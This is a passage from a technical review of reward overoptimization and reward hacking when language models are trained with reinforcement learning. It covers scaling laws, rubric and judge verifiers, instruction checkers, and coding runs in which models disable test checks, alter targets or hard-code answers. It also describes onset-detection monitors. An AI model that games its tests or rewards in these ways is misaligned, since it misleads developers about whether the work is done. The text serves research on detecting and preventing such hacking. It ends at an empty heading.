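| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

Nearly four-fifths of the gain comes in the first 10 nats. Between 25 and 100 nats, gold reward stays within about 6% of its peak. Because the curve is so flat there, a team with noisy measurements will struggle to locate the peak but will lose little reward by missing it slightly.

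### From KL to training steps

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the step count, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Combining this with the fitted law gives a forecast of true reward after a given number of steps, but this is an extrapolation that they did not test.

Let x be the current distance divided by the distance at the peak. The fitted law then reduces to

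R / R_peak = x(1 − log x),

whatever the values of a and b. If distance is proportional to steps, x is also the current step divided by the peak step. A run whose gold reward peaks at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700.

The forecast depends heavily on how KL grows, and KL does not always grow quadratically. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained open Pythia language models with a bonus for varied output instead of a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the same reward law held for these models, the decline would take much longer.

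| Steps, as a multiple of the peak step | Share of peak gold reward, KL growing with steps squared | Share of peak gold reward, KL growing with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 61% | 92% |
| 2.7 | about 0 | 82% |
| 4 | below zero | 61% |
| 7.4 | below zero | about 0 |

A team that logs KL at every step can see which column is closer to its run. With a strong KL penalty, KL levels off and neither column applies.

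### Proxy size

Gao and colleagues held the policy and the amount of comparison data fixed and varied only the size of the proxy. In the reinforcement learning formula, the same value of *a* fitted all the proxies, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. They interpret the fall in *b* as a gradual gain in robustness.

Because b appears inside an exponential, small reductions in it have large effects. In the worked example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak reward, from 1.48 to 3.01, and moves the peak from 55 nats to 403. At 403 nats, the policy trained on the weaker proxy had lost everything it gained. This sensitivity also makes the peak hard to predict. Overestimating b by 5% puts the predicted peak at 41 nats, and underestimating it by 5% puts it at 75.

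### The amount of comparison data

With a proxy of 12 million parameters, more comparisons gave higher gold reward and a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold, which surprised Gao and colleagues because it contradicted other internal results.

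Training the proxy on new comparisons improved it far more than repeating old ones. A proxy that assigns 50–50 odds to every comparison has a validation loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially higher gold reward.

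Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the height of the peak grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

Their argument treats optimisation as choosing the best of many candidate responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows with √(log N), so more data raises the attainable reward, but slowly. A separate argument shows that a policy within K nats of the starting policy cannot gain more than √(2K) standard deviations of true reward. Together these give an upper limit on the gain of

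σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of candidate responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further drift cannot raise the limit and adds only the risk of overoptimization. The formula gives a ceiling, however, and does not describe how fast reward falls afterwards.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With clean labels, √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation between proxies, and with realistic noise, which reversed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Plain log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and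 for the smallest proxy the difference was within statistical noise, so the result shows that returns diminish sharply but doesn't establish the exact formula.

On Aouad and colleagues' curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,300 raises the peak as much as going from 10,300 to 300,000. A single smooth curve covers the whole range, so the threshold near 2,000 comparisons may be specific to Gao and colleagues' setup. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policies, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning.

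### Policy size

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher gold reward. They repeated the comparison with a much larger proxy and got a similar result, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

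Later evidence suggests that a KL budget transfers less reliably from one policy to another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was severely overoptimised at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in either the smaller or the larger model. This does not refute Gao and colleagues' finding, because the training method differs from theirs. Still, a team that changes its policy should measure the curve again rather than reuse the old peak.

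### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants on the early part of each curve and checked them on the rest. This was a weaker test because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

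The reinforcement learning formula fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite but made predictions at high KL substantially less accurate. A power law also has a finite slope at zero, but it needs a third constant, and its best fits came close to the logarithmic formula. The first few nats of a run are therefore a poor basis for estimating a and b.

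Proxy scores were harder to model than gold scores. They looked roughly linear in d, but straight-line fits did not work well, and fits to the early part of a run underestimated later proxy scores. The formulas therefore predict gold reward but not the proxy-gold gap, which also requires a forecast of the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also warned that the laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own policies were too weak to do.

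### Decline without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of the methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference policy. The policy defines an implicit reward, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is high for responses that training has made more likely. Here β acts as the penalty coefficient, so a small β lets the policy drift further from the reference policy.

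Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization even with no reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. The gold reward was the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse.

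The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The general shape therefore carries over, but Gao and colleagues' two formulas fit too similarly to choose between them, and neither is reliable for extrapolating far past the peak in a DPO run.

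Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest overoptimised less and showed little or no decline with IPO. A likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger model is both a stronger policy and a better proxy. Gao and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the size of the proxy mattered a great deal.

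Longer summaries explain only part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO objective, and the win rate still rose and then fell. They suspect the correction might even make overoptimization worse.

### Why validation accuracy is a weak guide

Gao and colleagues suggested, on weak evidence, that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever their size and training data. If this is true, a team could judge a reward model by its validation loss before training a policy on it.

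If the proxy's error were only independent, normally distributed noise, the proxy would pick the better of two responses with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π, where s is the true reward gained per point of proxy reward. An accuracy of 75% would correspond to half a point of true reward per point of proxy reward, and true reward would never fall.

Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with their best-of-n results and found pairs of models that did not fit. They plotted results for two gold models. With the one trained on clean labels, gold reward hardly fell as KL grew, as the noise model predicts. With the one trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, gold reward declined noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The decline depends on where the proxy's mistakes are and whether optimisation leads there, and accuracy measures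 only how often the proxy is wrong on typical pairs.

Accuracy predicts the outcome a little better when the test pairs are chosen differently. For PPO, it predicted best on pairs of a high-ranking and a middling response, probably because training moves the policy towards high-ranking responses. For best-of-n, which optimises less aggressively, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67.

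The link between proxy and true reward is even weaker in direct methods. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward picked the preferred response and compared this with the win rate. The two measures had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation vanished among models of the same size. Training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

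### Reward models that reason before scoring

Many newer reward models write out an assessment before giving a verdict, which makes them more accurate on standard tests. This added accuracy does not seem to slow the decline in true reward, at least in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before answering, to pick the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold measure.

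At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that answered immediately. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 83% of test pairs, up from 60% before training. The researchers then used the judges to train policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and a DPO update made that story more likely. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate judge, which answered immediately, produced the better policy by the gold measure.

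When both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at a gold Elo of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's stories to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time. By then it scored below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no training. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training could also produce a better policy than the finished judge, which was more accurate.

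These results don't yet isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating labels, and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold judge supplied the labels and also answers without reasoning, so the answer-only judges may have picked up more of its quirks, which would inflate the gold scores of policies trained against them. The gold judge agrees with Reddit votes 79% of the time, but that figure was measured on stories written by people, not on those written by an optimised policy. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

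Raychev and colleagues did find the same advantage for larger proxies. Among the answer-only judges, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy it trained.

### Declines that end in collapse

The fitted curves describe averages that fall smoothly, but against some reward models the policy abandons the task. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. Against one Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. The paper rephrased the policy's solutions to a set of competition problems, scored them again, and found that style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

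The other model, from the Qwen family, mainly penalises wrong steps and gives no particular credit for progress. The policy trained against it ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response contains no mathematics, but it also contains no mistake for the reward model to penalise.

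## How the gap opens against language-model judges and partial checkers

Rewards that compare an answer with a list of written requirements fall between a reward model and an exact test. A rubric lists the points that a good answer to a particular question should cover, and a language-model verifier decides which of them the answer meets. An instruction checker is a short program that tests whether the answer obeys a rule, such as including exactly five numbers. A hand-built process check scores both a model's decision and the reasons it gives.

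In the simplest rubric reward, each criterion k has a positive weight w_k, and the verifier's verdict g_k is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

proxy reward = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

An answer that earns 6 of 10 weighted points scores 0.6. That score can be misleading if the verifier misjudges a criterion or the list of criteria omits something that matters. A better verifier can fix only the first problem.

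### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training, a judge's biases are mixed together. The CHERRL environment isolates one by adding a known bias to the judge's score. A second judge checks each answer for one chosen habit and awards a bonus if it is present. The main judge's score without the bonus, called the clean score, serves as the gold reward. To check the clean score, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

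Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks and planted one of four habits in each run: particular words (such as "feel free"), blessing phrases, self-praise or a three-part format. In six of the eight runs, the proxy kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The other two runs, with blessing phrases in instruction following and the three-part format in health answers, showed no hacking. The researchers suspect that the policy so rarely produced these habits by chance that training had little to reinforce.

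The onset rule, which combines the gap with the habit's frequency in top-scoring answers, put the six onsets between steps 68 and 478. The researchers counted the habit with fixed text patterns, so the rule doesn't rely entirely on the judge that awards the bonus. To explain the wide range of onsets, they looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and calculated an odds ratio for each habit: the odds of finding it in answers that do the task well, divided by the odds of finding it in answers that don't. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contain self-praise, for example, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or about 0.54.

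| Tasks and rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset | Benchmark points lost against training without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |

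Within each set of tasks, habits with lower odds ratios had later onsets. When a habit is as common in good answers as in poor ones, training for quality does nothing to suppress it, and the bonus soon makes it spread. Self-praise occurred mostly in poor answers, so training for quality worked against it for hundreds of steps. The ratio is less useful for comparing different tasks. Over the first 30 steps alone, it was 0.78 for particular words in health answers and 1.01 for the three-part format in instruction following, yet the onset for the words came 210 steps earlier.

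Self-praise was the last habit to appear in both sets of tasks, and it did the most damage. All three hacked VerInstruct models ended up below the untrained model on the instruction-following benchmark, but on HealthBench only the self-praise model did. Six runs are too few to establish a link between late onset and damage, but they show that hacking can still appear after a few hundred clean steps.

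Once a habit took hold, it usually spread to at least another 40% of answers within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other habits. When the bonus was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, particular words took hold in health answers at step 70 instead of step 133. The three-part format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers with either bonus.

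Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a run's logs for the onset. It gets the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or a description of the bias. It can choose which steps to read and can run its own statistics. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six hacked runs, and 82 of those came from the VerInstruct format run, whose onset is vague. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps missed all three health runs, and giving it the proxy scores did not help.

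The agent cost about five cents per run, but it worked on the logs of finished runs, so its accuracy shows how well it can identify when a hack began after the run is over. The test included only hacked runs, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent could also date a hack well but misidentify the cause. For example, it placed the start of the blessing phrases only seven steps late but described the habit as padding with commentary.

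### Verifiers that give credit too easily

Verifiers also make errors that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. For the gold reward, three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics, and a criterion counted as met only if all three judged it met. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% of both.

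Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the policy's new credit late in training was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions, showed about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

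True reward mostly stalled and then declined slightly, but the proxy reward showed neither change. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. On HealthBench, the researchers' outside check, the policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact peak may not be repeatable.

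The false credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood, the verifier might accept an answer that states only one of these facts. In 35% of cases, the verifier inferred a required statement that the answer never made, and in 29% it accepted a related statement instead, such as a different one about blood in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A language model sorted the cases, so the proportions are approximate.

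Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers per question. They then calculate each answer's average log-probability per token twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric).

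If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3. Δ is normally negative because these answers are more likely when the rubric is present. It rises towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. The comparison works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. They did in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, where their panel scores were between 0.75 and 0.83.

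Across the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, Δ peaked midway through training, while the proxy was highest at or near the last checkpoint. Δ also worked as a diagnostic for the two larger policies. However, it cannot reveal a bad rubric, because the rubric defines the answers it uses for comparison. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, Δ kept improving almost to the end, although the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

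### Requirements that leave out quality

For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the final checkpoint with those from the starting model. The panel preferred the final checkpoint on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8, and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9.

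The rubrics give about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence linking these changes to the rubric weights is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether reweighting the rubrics would prevent them.

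Quality fell less with the better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini. On the same seven-point scale, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. Part of the measured decline may come from the panel's instructions for comparing answers without the rubric, which said to mark down long lists with several errors. No people rated these answers. HealthBench would not have revealed the problem, because the policy's score on it rose for most of the run. HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should include, so it probably shares some of the training rubrics' error.

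Instruction checkers omit even more, because they give full reward to any answer that obeys the rule, whether or not it addresses the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered one request well without an extra rule. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

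Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of training on such a reward by using GRPO on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without reasoning. On average across the five settings, the share of rules obeyed on IFBench, a benchmark of this kind, rose from 27% to 45%. Answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Without reasoning, the smallest model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152, whereas rubric training had made answers longer.

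Quality fell by about 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had already obeyed the rules before training, which suggests that the difficulty of obeying the rules doesn't explain all of the loss. Publicly released models show a similar pattern. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the version trained with verifiable rewards obeyed more rules but gave worse answers than the DPO version before it. OLMo's training also included other tasks, so instruction checks may not be the only cause.

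### Correcting the instruction reward

Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule to identify what the checker leaves out. If x is the request, c the added rules and y the answer, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) + constant.

The checker tests only the first term on the right, which is high when the answer obeys the rules. The second term is high when the answer is a likely response to the request alone. The answer's average log-probability per token under the reference policy can serve as an estimate of this second term.

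Adding a bonus for this likelihood produced another hack. The smallest model, trained without reasoning, learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

The final method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the reference policy answers each request twice, once with the added rules and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, set the two ends of the band.

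- Below the band, the policy gets only the checker's reward.
- Within it, an answer that satisfies at least one rule gets an extra 0.1.
- Above it, the reward is zero, even if the answer obeys every rule.

With CALIF, the average share of rules obeyed rose from 27% to 35%, less than half the gain from training on the checker alone, while quality stayed about the same (4.5 before training, 4.6 after). For the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. At the setting that fully preserved quality, the share of rules obeyed rose by less than one percentage point, compared with nearly seven for CALIF. In two settings where Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge, quality was somewhat higher than with CALIF, but the models obeyed a smaller share of the rules.

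CALIF also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three rubric-based benchmarks, compared with 14 for training on the checker alone. It needs no extra model, but it assumes that the reference policy already answers the request well. It preserves the model's existing quality but offers little incentive to improve on it.

### Which flaws lower true reward

An exact oracle lets researchers compare different flaws on the same task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

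True reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a complete reason that the explanation covers. The researchers degraded this reward in seven ways and trained a model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Losses in the table below are measured against 0.871, the average true reward of two runs trained on the exact reward. Two figures in a cell come from two runs.

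| Verifier | Final true reward | Loss against exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 | — |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 | 0.18 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 0.16 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0.05 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.19, 0.22 |
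| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0.23 |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | 0.01 |

The two exact-reward runs differ by 0.07, so the smallest losses may be chance.

Proxy reward rose while true reward fell when the verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough, or only recall. Neither check penalises extra features, so the policy padded its explanations with them. For example, an explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, passes both checks in full, but its precision is 3/8 and its true reward is therefore 0.55. In the two runs that checked only whether the features were enough, the average number cited rose from between five and six to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other.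 The proxy ended near its maximum, while true reward fell below its starting level.

Padding, the long medical answers, the self-praise in CHERRL and the near-empty replies to instruction checkers were all easy for the policy to produce, and each raised the reward while lowering a quality the reward did not measure. The loose verifier in the rubric study caused a milder decline, perhaps because meeting its criteria often required better answers.

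It is uncertain how much padding lowers true reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second base model, checking only whether the features were enough lowered true reward by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The loss appeared in all ten repeats and exceeded two standard errors in seven. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, accounted for the difference.

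The model mostly stopped learning when only its decision was checked. It nearly always got the decision right, so all eight rollouts for a prompt usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps made no update. True reward ended slightly below its starting level, but the drop was smaller than the measurement error. In one repeat, however, checking only the decision lowered true reward as much as padding did, while the proxy stayed at its maximum throughout.

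Random misreading is harder to classify. Although Arunkumar and colleagues describe it as diluting the signal, at error rates of 15% and 30% the model ended about as far below its starting level as it did with padding. But this time the noisy proxy fell too, so a team watching it would have known something was wrong. With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature corrupts about 80% of rollouts.

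The missing rule did little harm, although it made the proxy badly wrong, with one run showing a proxy reward of 0.46 when true reward was 0.84. The update compares rollouts for the same prompt, so a verifier that scores them all too low can still train the model well if it ranks them correctly. Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, and they also use this rate to forecast a run's outcome. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. The repeats confirmed the direction of this difference but not its size.

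The language-model judge was harmless here, unlike the judges in CHERRL and the rubric study. It only identified which features an explanation cited, and an exact formula handled the rest of the scoring, so the judge had little opportunity to reward style or accept a vague answer. The result comes from a single run, and it supports using judges for narrow factual questions more than for grading whole answers.

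## Reward hacks that appear late in coding runs

A test suite runs the submitted program and checks its output, so padding or a confident tone earns no reward. The suite is still a proxy, because developers want a program that works on every valid input and the suite tests only some of them. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs will pass 10 tests with randomly chosen inputs about 60% of the time, and 50 such tests about 8% of the time.

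Tests are software that often runs alongside the code it checks. If that code can interfere with the test run, or if the model can edit the test files, a program can pass without solving the problem. Some hacks check for the test inputs and return memorised answers. Others tamper with the comparison between actual and expected output, or with how the test run reports its result. A model with access to the files can weaken the tests or replace the problem with an easier one, and an agent with internet access can copy a published solution.

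### Gold reward falls before hacks take over

Beigi and colleagues tracked both scores during a run whose tests had both weaknesses. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, on 3,200 problems from CodeContests. They deliberately left three loopholes in the proxy test suite. The prompts contained only the problem statements, with no hint of the loopholes.

The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Early in the run, most programs that passed the proxy were robust, meaning they passed both suites. As the gold pass rate fell, narrow programs, which passed only part of the complete suite, became more common. Outright hacks were the most common kind in roughly the last 60 steps.

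Sustained hacking began near step 164, about 60 steps after gold reward peaked. A team that looked only for outright hacks would have missed the first part of the decline. An incomplete test suite gives narrow programs the same reward as robust ones, even when the narrow programs contain no hack.

The model also produced hacks long before they became common. In one example, it used a hack at step 40, and its reasoning treated it as a proper solution. By step 140, its reasoning described the same hack as a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Across a fixed set of hacked solutions, the share that the model's reasoning treated as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it identified as failures rose from 11% to 74%.

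The researchers left the loopholes in on purpose, so these curves show what can happen when a test suite is exploitable. They don't measure how often it happens with ordinary suites.

### A small share of hacked examples

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, asked which models learn to hack without help and how little help the others need. Their environment turns a number puzzle into a coding task. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the function that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can alter either file so that the check passes. The gold reward comes from an exact check against the original puzzle.

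Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the 3B model ended with a hack rate of about 60%. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the loophole was open throughout.

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked to cheat, sometimes after failing to find a real solution. Filtering this way is a common method of cleaning such data, but it cannot remove hacks because they also pass the tests.

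After this fine-tuning, hack rates still started near zero, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most of the models that had previously resisted were exploiting the tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had the highest hack rates, peaking at 80 to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the puzzles when it always chose the most probable next token, and 85% under ordinary sampling. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run, its hack rate stayed near zero, so the few hacked examples had caused the hacking, not the fine-tuning itself.

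The examples affected which hack the model used as well as how often it hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been shown the examples, almost always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned only through reinforcement, changed the target to a number it could reach.

To vary the share of hacks without changing the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 answers and replaced some of the honest ones with hacks.

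| Model | Hack rate reached with 5% hacks in the data | Hack rate reached with 10 or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking began latest when the share of hacks was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how soon hacking spread, while for the two Qwen models it also affected how far it spread.

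A set of 2,000 answers with 5% hacks contains 100 hacks, about half as many as the original set. Yet Llama-3.2-3B, which stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the original set, reached about 80% after fine-tuning on the smaller one. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions. Honest examples may help prevent hacking, since Qwen2.5-3B reached 60% without fine-tuning but only 19% after fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest.

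Hacking also displaced legitimate solutions. In the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, true reward stopped rising when hacking began. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it fell, meaning the models had stopped solving puzzles they had previously solved.

Reward hacking carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems not used in training. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share with hacks rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. These hacks mostly hard-coded answers to the visible tests, which the models had not learned to do from the number puzzle. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model labelled the programs, and its labels agreed only moderately with human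 labels in some cases.

### Seeding hacks with descriptions

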